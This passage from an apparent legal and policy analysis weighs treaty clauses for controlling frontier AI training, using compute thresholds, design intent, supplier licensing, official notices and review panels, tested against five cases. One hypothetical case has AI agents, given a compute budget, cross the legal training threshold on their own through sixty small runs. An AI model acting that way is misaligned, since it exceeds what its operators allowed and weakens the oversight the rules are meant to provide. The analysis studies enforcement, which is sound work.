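> No one outside the consortium may develop or keep an AI system except for permitted purposes, and only if its type and scale are consistent with those purposes. Seeking reserved ability is not a permitted purpose.

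This adapts the general purpose criterion from chemical weapons law. Unlike the design clause, it would apply before anyone knew whether the model worked.

### Five test cases

In the first case, a company that plans to match the consortium's model stops a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. In the second, a start-up uses 2 × 10²³ operations to distil an older model that had reserved ability, and the new model can do most of what the older one could.

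The third company uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model for office work. It is not trying to build a frontier model, but its new training method works unexpectedly well and the model has reserved ability. In the fourth case, a research institute uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on weather and protein data. The model cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

The last company gives AI agents a computing budget and lets them choose their own experiments. They cross the threshold without being told to, by building one model in sixty rounds of 2 × 10²³ operations each, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total.

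| Test case | Number alone | Design clause | Supplier catch-all | Official notice | Purpose-based ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run kept just below the line | Allowed | Banned if records show the aim and the model succeeds | Licence needed if the supplier knows the aim and expects success | Suspended once notified | Banned if records show the aim |
| Small distilled model | Allowed | Banned if it succeeds; the choice of teacher is evidence of intent | Licence needed if the supplier knows the plan | Suspended once notified | Banned; the choice of teacher is evidence of purpose |
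| General-purpose office model | Allowed | Probably allowed, for lack of intent | No licence needed | Suspended once notified | Probably allowed at first |
| Large scientific model | Reserved | Still reserved | Licence needed | Still reserved | Still reserved |
| Research by AI agents | Reserved only if the rounds count together | Probably allowed, for lack of intent | Licence needed only if the supplier knows | Suspended once notified | May be banned because of its scale |

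For systems that the numerical definition misses, the official notice works best because it depends on what a model can do. But it has no effect until somebody tells the technical body about the model, and small distilled models are the easiest to hide.

In the first case, the company's decision to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations proves little by itself, since training the largest model the law allows is legal. The clauses apply because the company also planned to match the consortium's model. A competitor with the same compute and less ambitious plans would be free to continue. The threshold is therefore less useful to honest developers, who can no longer be sure a project is lawful just by counting operations.

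The scientific model illustrates the opposite problem, where the numerical definition covers too much. All four sample clauses extend the ban, so none of them can exempt this model. New York's phrase "designed for generality of output" would exempt it, and MIRI's draft would let the technical body authorise larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Design wording is safer for granting exemptions than for extending the ban, because the institute would have to show what it had built and officials could test whether the model was specialised.

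### Generality as a reason for control

The design clause fails completely if a court reads "specially designed" to require exclusive use, because a language model with reserved ability can always do other things too, such as write letters and translate menus. Release (b)(5) of the 2013 American definition might also exempt the model, since the developer of a general-purpose model could honestly produce ample evidence that it had no particular product in mind.

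The best reply is to make generality a ground for control. The EU definition requires "significant generality", and New York's law covers models designed for it. Under such wording, the letters and the menus would be evidence that the model belonged in the controlled class, and the agreement could leave out the general-purpose release.

This reply solves the legal problem but leaves a practical one. The chatbot on a cheap phone is also general, so the clause still needs an ability threshold to distinguish it from frontier models. Once the technical body can test for that threshold, it could ban every model that reaches it. Also requiring proof of special design would only narrow the ban. In the office-work case, an ability test alone would cover the model, but the design clause probably would not.

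Intent is still useful before there is a model to test. If a company's plan sets out a credible way to reach reserved ability, inspectors could stop the training run without waiting for the result. The purpose-based ban allows this, but the sample design clause does not, because it applies only if the model reaches that ability.

### What the supplier's customer is doing

A catch-all normally distinguishes a harmless item, such as a vacuum pump, from a harmful use of it. A reserved frontier does not make this distinction for the developer, because it forbids training the system even if the developer wants to use it only to look for new medicines.

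An agreement can restore the separation between item and end use by applying the catch-all to the developer's suppliers. The items are then chips and computing power, and the end use is the forbidden training run. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 already applies a similar control to chip sellers, but it applies regardless of what kind of model the customer will train.

The sample clause works well against a customer who divides a large run among several providers. Suppose a company needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations and buys a fifth of them from each of five cloud firms. Each firm sees only 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Under the clause, a firm that knows about the other four needs a licence, and the agreement could require every large customer to declare its total.

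The clause is much weaker against models below the numerical threshold. To apply it, the cloud firm would have to judge whether a customer's training run was likely to produce reserved ability, which developers themselves cannot reliably predict. A supplier catch-all would therefore help governments enforce the threshold but would rarely extend the ban to models below it.

Customers who own small clusters might not need a cloud firm. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Fifty such clusters could reach 10²⁵ if a developer found a way to train across them. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. These measures would do more than a rule that depends on what a seller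 knows, because someone could buy the chips from fifty different sellers.

### Whose intention counts

Under a design clause or a purpose-based ban, the developer is the first to judge its own intentions and writes most of the evidence about them. A company that wanted to match the consortium could describe its model as an office assistant in every document. The 2013 American definition has a similar weakness.

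Suppliers can again provide some of the answer. A cloud firm knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. It wants the customer's money, but it did not write the customer's plans and could lose its own business by lying about them. A company that runs its own data centres has no cloud firm to report its chip use, and the largest developers are the most likely to run their own.

Inspectors would therefore need evidence from the training itself. MIRI's draft would have developers submit their training code, their data and an estimate of the compute before any run above 10²² operations. If the data consisted mainly of another model's answers, that would be good evidence of distillation, regardless of the marketing plan. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These powers would probably let officials prove design in many cases. Without them, the third premise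 would depend on documents like the letter in *Lachman*, which a careful company would not write.

Intent is harder to establish when AI agents are involved, because a court might not be able to identify which agent's intent is in question. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several models working together.

A simpler rule would hold the company responsible for whatever its agents train. It could follow the Biological Weapons Convention's test of peaceful justification, so the company in the test case would have to explain why it needed sixty rounds of training on one model. If it had told its staff not to read the agents' reports, officials could treat that as wilful avoidance.

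The amount of compute is a weaker sign of its intended use than the amount of chlorine a waterworks orders, because nobody can say how much compute an AI office assistant should need. As training methods improve, an amount that looked modest last year may be enough to train a frontier model.

### The burden on permitted work

The fourth premise depends on how far below the numerical threshold the clauses apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while probably millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A design clause without a compute minimum could require anyone in the larger group to show that a hobby project was not an attempt to reach the frontier.

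An agreement could exempt small projects. MIRI's draft exempts training runs below 10²² operations from monitoring. Reaching that limit would take 16 H100s about a week, and Scher and colleagues think hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. The clauses would still apply to the distilled model in the test case, at 2 × 10²³ operations. But if efficiency triples each year, developers could make the same model with fewer than 10²² operations in about three years. Governments would then have to lower the limit or accept that some dangerous models would be exempt.

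The official notice burdens permitted work least, because a developer has no duty until a notice arrives. The purpose-based ban burdens it most, because every developer must be able to justify its project from the start. For chemicals, the justification is often obvious from what a factory makes. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so its developer could always name a permitted one, and an inspector would struggle to decide whether to believe the developer.

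### Who could issue notices, and who could review them

The consortium should not issue notices, because it would be deciding which of its potential competitors to stop. The technical body in MIRI's draft is a better candidate. It would inspect training runs, and could pause one run or a whole class of them if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Its director-general could also change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

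Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so the American and Chinese governments could each cancel notices to their own companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to block it. In a council of two, the same rule would keep a notice in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Neither government is likely to accept that unless it trusts the people reviewing the evidence.

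The draft's dispute procedure is fast but open only to governments. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, and the council can then rule. A developer that thought a notice was mistaken would have to persuade its own government to complain.

In EU law, Article 52 (as reproduced by Hannes Snellman) lets the developer of a designated model ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A company that has changed its model could use this procedure, but one that thinks the original designation was wrong would have to go to court.

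A treaty could combine these procedures. The technical body would give the developer its reasons and test results with the notice, and a panel of independent scientists would hear both sides. The panel would have to meet within days, because the June 2026 letter to Anthropic caused its damage in 18 days. If the panel did not confirm the notice within 30 days, the notice would lapse.

The technical body should also publish each notice, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Other developers could then use the ability that led to the notice as a standard for judging their own models, and the body could add that ability to the agreement's published tests. The body would still depend mainly on inspectors, suppliers and whistleblowers to find the models in the first place.
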